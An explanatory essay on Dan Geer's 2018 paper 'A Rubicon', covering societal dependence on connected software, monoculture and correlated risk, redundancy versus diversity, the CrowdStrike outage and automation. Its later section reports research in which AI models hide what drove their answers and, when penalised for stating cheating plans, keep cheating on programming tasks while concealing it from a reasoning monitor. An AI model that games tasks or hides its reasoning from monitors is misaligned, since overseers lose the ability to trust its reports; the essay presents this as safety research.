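# Dan Geer's "A Rubicon" (2018): dependence on connected software, automation and the loss of non-digital alternatives

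## Dan Geer's work on dependence and risk before 2018

*A Rubicon* is an essay by Dan Geer, an American specialist in computer security and risk management. The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, published it on 5 February 2018 as Aegis Series Paper No. 1801, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, also published it. Geer argues that society depends on connected software so heavily, and through so many hidden links, that nobody can estimate the harm a spreading failure might do. He concludes that people should keep non-digital ways of doing things in regular use now, because no country could afford to rebuild them once they were gone. He also argues that nobody should trust a machine-learning algorithm unless people can find out, on demand and in a useful form, why it made a given decision.

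The title refers to the river in northern Italy that Julius Caesar crossed with an army in 49 BC, starting a civil war. In the last line, Geer places society on the bank of the river, not yet across.

Geer had developed most of the argument of *A Rubicon* over the previous fifteen years, in several essays, a series of conference speeches and a report that lost him a job. Parts of the paper repeat, almost word for word, text he had published in 2012.

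Geer studied electrical engineering at MIT and then earned a doctorate in biostatistics, the statistics of health and disease, at Harvard. At MIT he managed technical development for Project Athena, which began in 1983 and connected the campus's computers into one system. Athena produced Kerberos, software that lets two parties on a network prove their identities to each other. Geer recalled in *Cybersecurity and National Policy* (2010) that the design assumed the two parties' machines were secure and only the network between them was not. By 2010 he no longer assumed the machines were secure, because an attacker might well already control the one at the other end, which would make a secure connection to it worth very little.

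He later joined In-Q-Tel, a not-for-profit firm that invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies. He was its chief information security officer when *A Rubicon* came out and is now a senior fellow there. Teresa Shea, a former director of signals intelligence at the National Security Agency, interviewed him for The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*. She mentions that he lives on a small farm in rural Tennessee, where his only phone is a landline.

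### The 2003 report on Microsoft

In September 2003 Geer was chief technology officer of AtStake, a security consultancy in Cambridge, Massachusetts. That month he and six co-authors, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, released "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly". The paper criticized the US government's reliance on Microsoft software and described the problem as a "monoculture", a term from farming. When a whole county grows one strain of a crop, a blight that can kill one plant can kill all of them. Similarly, computers that run the same operating system share the same flaws, so an attacker who works out how to break into one can break into the rest. The most common system is also the most rewarding one for attackers to study, because writing an attack takes the same effort whether it works on a thousand machines or a hundred million.

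The report described a correlated risk, the chance that many things fail together because they share a cause. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand houses, each with a 1 percent chance of flooding in any given year. If each house is in a different valley, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than twenty-five. If they are all on one flood plain, it will see no claims in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and a thousand claims in the other. The average is ten claims a year in both cases, but a thousand claims in one year would bankrupt the insurer.

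Geer lost his job within a day of the report's release. Microsoft was a client of his employer, AtStake. In a statement quoted by Bridis (2003) of the Associated Press, AtStake said that Geer's part in the report was "not sanctioned" and that the report's opinions were out of line with its own. The company would not say whether he had resigned. An AtStake official told Verton (2003) of *Computerworld* anonymously that the company had fired Geer out of respect for its clients, not because of anything in the report. Both AtStake and Microsoft said Microsoft had played no part. Schneier told Bridis that other experts had supported the work but could not put their names to it. A publisher of trade magazines also refused to send its subscribers a paid announcement of the report, saying the material was too sensitive. By December, Geer was chief scientist at Verdasys, a security start-up (Messmer,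 2003).

The report was open to fair criticism. Its sponsor, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, was a trade group whose members included some of Microsoft's biggest rivals. Chris Wysopal, AtStake's research director, objected that security is much more complicated than this one issue. Geer himself made the best defence of monoculture in 2010. He argued that making machines nearly identical was an organisation's only hope of managing them consistently. An organisation that chooses a monoculture is betting that a rare disaster will be easier to bear than permanent inconsistency. Geer sympathised with people who make that bet but still thought it dangerous, because one piece of malicious software would then have the effect of ten million.

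Three years after the report, Geer told eWeek (2006) that the risks of the monoculture had not changed, but that Microsoft's direction gave him a sense of "total vindication". He pointed in particular to Windows Vista, which randomized where parts of programs were placed in memory, so that an attack relying on a fixed address would work on some machines and fail on others. This made copies of Windows slightly different from one another, though they still shared most of their code.

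### Dependence as the source of risk

In 2003 Geer wrote about the risk from one company's product. By 2010 he had moved to a general account, in which he called dependence "the root source of risk". Dependence here means relying on something in such a way that its failure harms you. A family whose only heating is electric depends on the power grid much more than a family that also has a wood stove, though both use it. In the interview with The Cipher Brief, Geer said that nobody is at risk from the loss of a thing unless they depend on it, and that the thing can be as abstract as peace.

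Geer's formula leaves out how likely a system is to fail. Two towns may depend equally on the dams above them, but the town below a cracked dam is in more danger. The formula does identify the part of the risk that a society chooses for itself, often without noticing, each time it adopts something new.

From this he drew the definition of security he has used ever since, "the absence of unmitigatable surprise". Surprises will still happen, but a person is secure if they can limit the harm from each one. More dependence makes this harder. In Geer's account, complexity makes it harder still, because it hides which parts of a system rely on which others. Surprises may then happen less often, but they are less expected when they do. He thought society's dependence on computers was already too great for anyone to measure or undo.

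Geer was once asked which of these risks were serious enough to concern a whole nation, and he answered that only two kinds were. One is the single point of failure, a component whose loss stops the whole system. His example was the red telephone on the US President's desk, which has to be a single point because twenty-three red telephones would be far worse than one. The only option is to pay for layers of protection around it. The other kind is cascade failure, in which a failure spreads from one system to others that depend on it. For example, when a power station drops off the grid, the remaining stations take up its load, and if the weakest of them then fails, the load on the others rises again. By 2010 he had added a third national concern, the difficulty of vouching for devices whose parts come through global supply chains, but *A Rubicon* returns to two.

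In a 2010 essay, Geer advised giving up on avoiding risk and learning to absorb it. He argued that governments and companies should assume that opponents have already broken into their systems, and should be able to keep working while those systems are damaged. He did not expect buyers to demand this, because he saw no sign that the public or the government wanted security enough to drive a market for it. He did not say in that essay what people would fall back on when the damaged system was the computer network itself.

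### People who stay offline

He answered that question two years later in *The Future of Security* (Geer, 2012), an essay shortened from a keynote speech in Denver. It began with a Pew Research Center survey, which found that one American adult in five did not use the Internet. Almost half of those people said the main reason was that it was not relevant to them. Geer thought that it was relevant to them, and that these non-users were very useful to everyone else.

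Geer held that dependence on the Internet, unlike dependence on television, is transitive, meaning that if A depends on B and B depends on C, then A depends on C. Suppose a woman owns neither a television nor a computer and buys her bread from a baker who has both. If the baker's television fails, she can still buy bread. If the Internet fails, the baker may be unable to order flour, take card payments or pay the driver, and she may go without. A person who refuses to use the Internet is therefore still exposed to its failure through the people they deal with, unless they live as people did before industry.

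Geer later used the word "interdependence" for dependence passed along such a chain, and in *A Rubicon* he treats it as the same thing as correlated risk. This skips a step, because a thousand people could have chains ending at a thousand different suppliers, and they would have no special reason to fail together. The risks become correlated when the chains meet, and Geer's argument depends on the fact that so many now meet at the Internet.

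Geer called people who refuse to go online "rejectionists" and described them as "a kind of fail-safe". They are useful because other people have to keep non-digital procedures running for them. While some customers still pay by cheque or send letters, somebody has to know how to handle both, and the procedures remain available for a day when everyone needs them. If society forced the rejectionists online, it would lose what remains of that backup.

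Geer's evidence was a computer failure at Beth Israel hospital in Boston. On 13 November 2002, researchers unintentionally flooded the network with shared data and the hospital's computers went down completely. The hospital went back to paper for four days. Doctors and laboratory staff over fifty could cope because they had worked that way before, but most of the others could not. The case is strong evidence for the value of old methods but weaker evidence for the value of people who refuse new technology, since the staff who coped were ordinary computer users who remembered working on paper. It also suggests that this reserve of experience runs down quickly, as anyone who was over fifty at the time is now at least seventy-four.

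Geer worried that new projects were removing these reserves while adding new ways to fail. He named two that the Obama administration was promoting, electronic health records and the "smart grid", which runs the electricity supply through networked controls. Electronic health records need power, networks, computers and displays all to be working at once. The smart grid needs accurate clocks and remote controls whose reported state is always correct. Both were open to common-mode failure, in which one fault disables several components at once because they share a design, part or supplier. Geer wanted manual means preserved because a paper file or a hand-turned valve does not share the network's faults. He admitted that he did not yet have a fully working model of how to do this.

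The 2012 essay closes with an argument that Geer reused in 2018 with small changes. People underestimate a dependence they cannot measure, so they secure it only for the short run. As failures become rarer, people assume the system is safe and depend on it even more. An insurer on the flood plain could be misled in the same way. It would have about a three-in-four chance of getting through its first thirty years without a claim, and would then put the average yearly loss at zero when it is really ten houses. Statisticians call this pattern, in which rare extreme events account for much of the total harm, a heavy tail. A record of ordinary years therefore gives little idea of the danger. By 2018 Geer had made the connection explicit, writing that unacknowledged correlations produce heavy tails "by definition".

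In 2013 he published "Resolved: the Internet is no place for critical infrastructure", whose title extends the argument from private lives to power, water and the other services a country cannot do without. Nussbaum notes in *Dan Geer Keynote on "Intelligence" and His Remarkable Body of Work*, a 2015 guide to the writings, that many of the 2013 piece's themes and examples came back in Geer's better-known speeches. The largest audience was at the 2014 Black Hat conference in Las Vegas, where nearly 5,000 security professionals heard him say that "bounding dependence is the only way out", according to CRN's *Internet Security Luminary Calls For Reducing Digital Dependence* (2014). This time he also proposed ten policies. According to the Internet Society's *Dan Geer Revisits 2014 BlackHat Recommendations* (2016), they included compulsory reporting of security failures, legal liability for software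 makers, and alternative off-network controls for systems such as utility grids and government databases.

### The MITRE proposal of 2017

In 2017 Emily Frye and Quentin Hodgson of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, reached the same conclusion and called for the country to spend money on keeping some of its old analog equipment. The Slashdot contributor chicksdaddy relayed their case in *Experts Call For Preserving Copper, Pneumatic Systems As Hedge For Cyber Risk*, drawing on a report in The Security Ledger. Water, electricity, communications, transport and emergency services had once run on separate systems but now ran increasingly on Internet-type networks. Frye and Hodgson wrote that "humans have yet to design a digital system that cannot be compromised". They wanted to keep pneumatic water pumps and a core of copper telephone lines, along with the spare parts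 and skills needed to make analog telephones work.

They granted that removing the copper was the right business decision for a telephone company. They objected to what replaced it as a backup, usually another server, router or data centre that the same attacker could reach. This is close to Geer's view that a spare copy of a vulnerable machine does not protect against someone who knows the vulnerability.

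One reader of chicksdaddy's post objected that the copper lines had plugged into digital switches at the telephone exchange since the 1980s anyway. Others answered that batteries at the exchange kept the phones working through a power cut, and that an older switch could not be controlled from the Internet. But another reader reported that telephone companies were already replacing those switches with models built on Internet technology. Where they had done so, keeping the copper would preserve little of the old network's independence, because calls would still pass through the kind of equipment that Frye and Hodgson wanted to be able to do without.

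## The 2018 argument: how shared dependence spreads failure

In *A Rubicon*, Geer makes an argument about risk that he had mostly published by 2012. He reasons that because nobody can estimate how heavily a whole society depends on digital systems, people underestimate that dependence and secure the systems only for the short run. Their repairs make failures rarer, which encourages them to depend on the systems even more. Geer saw the same cycle in aviation, where pilots lose skill as automation takes over their work, and he thought that only deliberate action would break it.

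The fact that nobody can estimate a dependence does not by itself mean that people will underestimate it, since they might guess too high as easily as too low. The best defence of this step is that people count only the dependences they know about. When a hospital lists the systems it relies on, any it misses make the total too low. This defence applies to the number of dependences, but it does not show that people underestimate the harm from losing each one, which they may well exaggerate.

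Software engineering research supports the claim that nobody can make the estimate. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that statistical testing cannot establish how reliable such software is, largely because the tests would take too long. To test whether a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about a billion hours, which is 114,000 years on one machine. Measuring the reliability of a whole society's programs, and the links between them, would be harder still.

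Geer described two national risks, single points of failure and cascade failures. A single point of failure is visible, and his 2018 example was the root of the Domain Name System, the master directory that computers use to turn Internet names into numerical addresses. He thought that protecting it took money rather than research. Hidden links matter most for cascade failures, which spread along links that nobody has noticed. Geer compared stopping a cascade to stopping a forest fire, which takes a strip of ground already cleared of anything that burns.

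Geer defines security as the absence of surprise that cannot be mitigated, which explains why cascades worried him so much. A single event can both cause the surprise and remove the means of limiting the harm. For example, a hospital that loses its network may also lose its telephones, pagers and backup records if they all depend on that network.

### Three strategies

Geer saw three obvious ways to deal with the risk that had already built up. The first is to pause, adding nothing new until people have found and removed the dangers in existing systems. He called this the easiest of the three technically and the hardest politically. Microsoft had done it about fifteen years earlier, when it stopped new deployment and started again where necessary. Bill Gates put the cost at more than $100 million. Geer cited a 2006 study by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter as evidence that a stable program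 under stable management sheds its vulnerabilities over time, which is some reason to think a pause works. But a pause across an economy would be harder than Microsoft's, because every competitor would have to stop at once.

The other two strategies follow from how availability is calculated. If a system runs an average of M hours between failures and takes R hours to repair, it works M/(M + R) of the time. A system with 1,000 hours between failures and 10-hour repairs works 99 percent of the time. Making failures ten times rarer raises this to 99.9 percent, and so does making repairs ten times faster. To work all of the time, a system must either never fail or recover instantly.

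Geer thought that software makers would accept the discipline needed for "never fail" only under threat of force, and that they would have to stop putting innovation first. If Butler and Finelli are right, testing could not confirm that the makers had succeeded. Instant recovery would require machines to make repairs unsupervised, because people are too slow to take part, and Geer warned of "runaway trains". A mistake in the repair system would then spread as fast as the repairs.

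### Redundancy and diversity

Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, keeping spare copies of a component. Geer accepts this where parts wear out, but he argues that redundancy adds to risk against an intelligent opponent. The defence in that case, he argues, should be diversity, meaning different mechanisms that do the same job but do not fail in the same way.

Suppose a water company has three identical pump controllers and needs only one of them to work. If each has a 0.01 chance of failing at random in a given year, independently of the others, all three fail in the same year with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose an attacker has a 0.1 chance of finding an attack that works on the controllers' shared design. That attack disables all three, so the company loses its pumps with probability 0.1, the same as if it had only one controller.

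Geer's claim that redundancy makes matters worse needs a further condition. Suppose each of the three controllers has its own remote login, the attacker has an independent 0.1 chance of breaking through each login, and control of one controller gives control of all. The attacker fails only if all three logins hold, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Because each spare gives the attacker another way in, the risk rises from 0.1 with one controller to 0.271 with three.

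Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 probability of defeating each of three different mechanisms, and the outcomes are independent. The probability of losing all three is then 0.001. If all three also rely on one power supply that nobody has noticed, and it fails with probability 0.02, the probability of losing all three rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021. The power supply accounts for about 95 percent of that risk, so adding a fourth mechanism would barely help, while finding and replacing the shared power supply would remove nearly all of it.

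Diversity also has a limit that Geer does not discuss. It helps a service stay running but does not keep the data secret. If three different systems each hold the same customer records, a thief needs to break into only one, so the risk is again 0.271.

Some readers thought Geer had been too hard on redundancy. In a comment on a post about the paper on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2018), Clive Robinson objected that redundancy sometimes makes an attacker's job much harder, and pointed to his earlier comments on voting protocols. In a three-unit voting system, each unit computes an answer and the majority wins, so an attacker has to control at least two units. If breaches are independent and each has a 0.1 chance of success, the attacker's chance of controlling the majority is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.001, or 0.028, compared with 0.1 for a single unit.

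Robinson is right whenever breaking into one unit does not help the attacker break into the next. This can be true even of identical machines, if each has a different password. It is no longer true when a flaw in the shared design lets the attacker into all of them, or when the attacker can reach the component that counts the votes. Another commenter, Sancho_P, had worked on systems with three independent sensors, processors and voters, and recalled that they often shared mechanical parts and that these parts failed.

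### Do separate designs fail separately?

The figure of 0.001 assumes that different mechanisms fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities work separately from the same specification, for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The experimenters then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

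Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 cases, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from both universities failed on the same cases. Several of the mistakes were easy to make. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to test for 180.

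Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, and they said only that multiple versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains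 them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. More than half of the single-program failures came from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, and any two sound partners would outvote it. The worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one program makes, but if two members of a group share a mistake, they outvote the one that is right.

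Both experiments therefore suggest that buying software from three suppliers gives real protection, though less than multiplying their failure probabilities implies. They also support Geer's preference for mechanisms that differ in kind, since a paper ledger cannot contain a programming error. But a clerk who follows a wrong rule by hand will get the same wrong answer as a computer programmed with that rule.

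### Singleton technologies

Diversity requires alternatives, and Geer thought they were disappearing. He used the term "singleton technology" for a technology, standard or service so widely adopted that its alternatives vanish. His explanation starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that a firm grows until organising work internally costs more than buying it from others. The Internet lowered both costs, but in Geer's view it lowered the cost of organising work internally more, so firms could consolidate worldwide. Markets and governments that choose the most efficient method then discard the alternatives.

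The term covers much more than the Microsoft monoculture described in the 2003 report. One of Geer's examples was KRACK, a flaw in the standard that protects Wi-Fi connections, which exposed devices from many makers because they all followed the standard correctly. Another was Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processor chips that competing chipmakers shared because similar pressures had led them to similar designs, much as the students had made similar mistakes. Geer also cited the potato in Ireland, which helped the population double in sixty years. By the start of the famine, most people lived on potatoes and milk alone.

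Wide adoption makes a technology's failure more harmful, but to be hazardous the technology must also have some way of failing everywhere at once. Software has one, because its copies are identical and most of them are connected. Geer therefore goes too far when he writes that a widely adopted technology is hazardous "merely and entirely" because of the level of its adoption. Almost everyone uses the same ten numerals, for example, and no event could disable them all.

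### Are cyber losses heavy-tailed, and are they growing?

Geer's claim about heavy tails is easier to check than his claim about dependence, because insurers and researchers collect figures on losses. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied how many people's personal records each incident exposed. They found that the chance of an incident exceeding size V fell in proportion to 1/V<sup>0.7</sup>, so an incident ten times as large was only about five times as rare. When that exponent is below 1, the average size never stabilizes as more incidents are recorded, because sooner or later one is large enough to raise it substantially.

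Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, found the same pattern in financial losses, using a commercial database of incidents from 2008 to 2020. For malicious data breaches, the median loss was $530,000 and the mean about $25 million. They concluded that most kinds of cyber loss have no finite mean, which would make them very hard to insure. But fewer than 3 percent of the incidents had the loss figures and company details they needed, and those may not be typical. The heavy tail is well established, but the finding of an infinite mean also depends on which curve is fitted to the data. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) reports that two curves with finite means fit the largest hacks since 2014 well, and that the data could not distinguish between them.

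The evidence on growth in losses is mixed. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which a US government agency sponsored, compares 2008 with 2024. The median loss rose fifteenfold, from $190,000 to almost $3 million, while the extreme losses it tracks rose fivefold, to $32 million. The extreme loss therefore fell from about 34 times the median to about 11 times. Those figures don't fit Geer's prediction that tails would never again be as thin as in 2018. The pattern may be different for the very largest losses. The IMF's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024) puts extreme losses at $2.5 billion, more than four times their size in 2017. However, the insurer Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that the severity of its claims had fallen by more than half, and attributes this to large companies' spending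 on security.

Most of these figures describe losses to single organisations, whereas Geer's argument is about failures that spread. Many also concern stolen records, which diversity would not have protected. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) is more relevant because it covers the 50 largest incidents that involved several organisations. Insiders or third parties played a part in 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99 percent of the recorded losses. But Barbosa, Chen and colleagues, writing for the IMF in April 2024, noted that no cyber incident had yet been systemic, meaning large enough to threaten the whole financial system. Geer's reasoning predicts a long quiet period before a disaster, so the lack of a systemic incident so far neither refutes it nor counts as evidence for it.

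### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Three months later, an accident tested the argument better. CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon software runs in the core of Windows and watches for signs of attack. The company regularly sends it small files describing new threats. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines on 19 July 2024, under 1 percent of the total by Microsoft's count, and disrupted hospitals, airlines and other organisations. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported that the file was available for only 78 minutes.

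CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. A feature added in February expected 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value in the twenty-first place, so the program never tried to read it. The July file required the program to read that value. With no check to stop it, the program read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's validation tool had passed the file because it also expected 21 pieces of data. The company had not released the file in stages. By 29 July about 99 percent of the affected software was back online.

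A week after the outage, Geer (2024) wrote in *It Is Time to Act* that there was, in a basic sense, nothing new to say about it. He repeated that redundancy makes random faults less likely to spread but intentional faults more likely to. He also wrote that "a jillion devices all alike" offer no protection.

The outage fits the second statement much better than the first. Nobody intended it, yet a spare machine running the same software would have crashed too. Geer's 2018 division into random faults and intelligent opponents has no clear place for an honest mistake copied onto millions of machines. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* more usefully distinguishes parts that wear out, which tend to fail separately, from faults in a design, which may not. By that distinction, a bad update belongs with an attack, because both reach every copy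 through something the copies share. Geer could have made the same distinction in 2018, since he wrote that software mechanisms almost always have failures in common and manual ones almost never do. Correcting his division strengthens his case, because a society can suffer this kind of failure without having an enemy.

Diversity limited the damage, since machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. The company's own remedy takes less effort than running a mix of systems. It now releases such files to a small group of machines first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. This makes otherwise identical machines differ briefly, so a bad file should stop at the first group. Staging does not help against an attacker who finds a flaw that every machine already has, so it does only part of what Geer wanted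 diversity to do.

Geer's article proposed other remedies. He made "no silent failure" the highest goal of security engineering, because nobody can limit harm they do not know about. The flaw in Falcon had gone unnoticed since February, but the failure was obvious within minutes, and noticing it did not restore the machines. For such failures, Geer also wanted organisations to build and test ways of coping beforehand.

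Geer concluded that security policy and competition policy now belong together, because cascading failures will continue as long as any technology can become universal. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage doesn't fit this argument neatly. It hit fewer than 1% of Windows machines, so a limit on market share would be hard to apply, and the damage was so wide because hospitals and airlines were running those machines. To prevent a repeat through competition policy, a regulator would have to know which suppliers essential services share, including the specialist firms that Geer says create risks their customers cannot see.

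## Geer's claims about automation and AI, 2016 to 2026

Geer worried about software that spreads failure and also about software that makes decisions without people. He dated the shift to automated decisions from 4 August 2016, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven machines spent most of a day attacking one another's software and repairing their own, with no human help.

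More than a hundred teams had started, according to *CGC*, DARPA's summary of the programme. Each finalist's machine received programs that nobody had analysed before and had to find their flaws, write patches, and locate the same flaws in its rivals' copies. Judges also scored whether the software still worked, so a machine gained little by protecting a program in a way that broke it. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

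The contest was simpler than real security work. Its programs could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, compared with more than three hundred for an ordinary Linux program. Mayhem then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge, had told DARPA (2016) that any finish except last would be shocking. Mayhem came last, although it was at times ahead of some human teams.

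Geer still called the contest the third turning point in computer security. The first came in 1995, when Microsoft included Internet networking in Windows 95 and so connected a system designed for one owner on a private network to millions of strangers. The second came in about 2006, when professionals replaced show-offs as the main attackers. Because professionals didn't publicise the flaws they found, as show-offs had, attacks using undisclosed flaws became the biggest threat. After the third, Geer expected programs to take over defensive work that had needed human experts. He also quoted Walker's admission that every security tool is "dual-use", since a program that finds flaws to repair can also be used to find flaws to attack.

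Geer was right about the direction, though this ability spread through AI models that did not exist in 2016. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026), Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who has twice worked on cybersecurity at the White House, recalls that Mayhem had found nearly 14,000 flaws in Debian, a version of Linux, and picked out 250 that were new. That took a dedicated team and a specialised supercomputer. Healey writes that the latest AI models give everyone the same power.

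### Two ways to respond

Geer assumed that attackers have a permanent structural advantage and that complexity increases it. The usual explanation is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender must close them all. He saw two possible responses.

Defenders could try to outspend attackers on protective algorithms. Geer thought these algorithms would have to modify themselves to keep up, so people would rely on programs whose current workings nobody had written. Alternatively, society could divide its systems so that an attacker could reach less at once. A port, for example, could run its cranes, payroll and visitors' Wi-Fi on three unconnected networks. It would pay for more equipment and lose some convenience, but someone who broke into the payroll network could not stop the cranes. Geer favoured division, which gives up efficiency for resilience. But he did not expect the arms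 race between attackers and defenders to stop, and he proposed a rule for the algorithms it would produce.

### Asking an algorithm why

The rule requires "interrogatability", a term Geer credited to Michael Osborne of Oxford University. It means that people must be able to find out why a machine-learned algorithm made a decision before they trust it. Geer's example was a self-driving car that kills its passenger, perhaps because there were fifteen people on the pavement. He thought human self-determination required that there be an answer, even if the passenger's family hated it.

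Ordinary software has source code that a programmer can read, but a machine-learned system gets most of its behaviour from examples. Geer told The Cipher Brief that we now have "source data" instead of source code. Reading a million examples does not explain why such a system rejected a particular loan application.

Geer wanted people to secure interrogatability, the ability to ask an algorithm for its reasons, before they came to depend on it. A bank choosing a lending program can refuse one that gives no reasons. Ten years later, when its experienced loan officers have retired, the bank may be unable to lend without the program, and would then have no bargaining power to demand reasons.

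Geer held that an algorithm is autonomous if people cannot interrogate it, cannot correct it, or cannot locate it. This definition is too broad, because a lost pocket calculator meets the third condition. It works better as a list of ways to lose control of an algorithm that matters. As Geer suspected, the conditions also reinforce one another, since people who cannot find a program will have trouble correcting it.

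He added that it was prudent to assume "algorithms will learn to lie to us". This makes his rule much harder to satisfy, because a program that can lie can also give a false but convincing reason. People need a way to check the reason without relying on the program.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic have since tested whether AI models' stated reasons match what drives their answers, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. In most of these cases, then, a person who asked for the reason would have read a plausible argument that left out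 the hint that had changed the answer.

A model can give a false explanation without lying. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how a smaller Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. Tracing the computation gives people the independent check that Geer's rule requires, but the researchers got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

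Geer's fear of lying has more direct support from an OpenAI experiment, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. They had one model read another's written reasoning to catch it cheating on programming tasks. This worked well because the cheating model often wrote down its plan. But when they penalised it for writing such plans, the pressure to give acceptable reasons made its reasoning less informative, because it learned to keep cheating without mentioning the plans.

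The results are better when a model can't do a task without writing out the steps. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor on such tasks. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, especially about long and difficult plans. But it doesn't meet Geer's standard, which requires a usable answer about any decision on demand. By that standard, nobody should have trusted the models of 2025.

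An algorithm could instead be judged by its results, as some medicines have been. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because patients got better. Trials can likewise show that an algorithm is right 99 times in 100, even if nobody can say why. But they show this only for cases like the ones tested, and Geer's main concern was the rare case unlike any before it. An explanation matters most in such cases, because it can reveal that a program has been getting the right answers for a bad reason.

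### Algorithms and the use of force

Geer extended the argument from trust to political freedom. He reasoned that a government without its people's consent needs police to make them obey. He quoted the business scholar Clayton Christensen's remark that without religion "you can't hire enough police", and replied that "you can hire enough algorithms". He concluded that a free society must not let algorithms gain a monopoly on force, in a wide or a narrow sense, and that to prevent this it has to keep tolerating activities that algorithms do not manage. The narrow sense presumably covers weapons and policing, and the wide sense any system that can compel people, for example by cutting off their money.

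Geer found it hard to imagine an algorithm allowing anything against its rules, except through built-in randomness. This premise is weak, because a speed camera can be set with a margin and a language model can take circumstances into account. His stronger premise is that a ruler who needs thousands of police officers has to worry that they will refuse an order. Replacing the officers with machines removes that restraint on the ruler, even if the machines are lenient.

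### Losing the skill to take over

People can overrule an algorithm only if they can still do the task themselves. Geer cited the journalist William Langewiesche's account of Air France flight 447 as evidence that people lose this ability.

On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never recognised the stall, although a stall warning sounded repeatedly. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. It would have stayed in the air if the crew had held its attitude and engine power steady.

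Langewiesche described a spiral in which pilots make mistakes, so designers automate more of the flying. Pilots then get less practice and fly worse, which leads designers to automate still more. Automation also handles the quiet hours but returns control to pilots in an emergency, when they most need help. Geer expected the same problems from a proposal to allow only self-driving cars on part of an American motorway.

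In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested which skills fade. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation in stages. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were a little rusty but mostly sound. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising failed instruments. This fits flight 447, whose crew misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. It also suggests that requiring a minimum number of hand-flown take-offs and landings every six months, as *Aviation Week* proposed in 2013, would address only part of the problem.

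Automation has nevertheless made flying safer overall, as Langewiesche acknowledged. He wrote that airline safety had improved fivefold since the shift to automated cockpits began in the 1980s, to one fatal accident in every five million departures. Better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed. Automation can make flying safer even if pilots lose skill. For example, if it cut the number of emergencies from 100 to 10 but doubled the share that crews mishandle from 10 to 20 percent, accidents would still fall from ten to two.

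The same trade-off can turn out differently for a whole society. An aircraft emergency usually involves one crew, while other flights continue. If a shared system fails everywhere, everyone needs the lost skill at once, and nobody has experts to lend.

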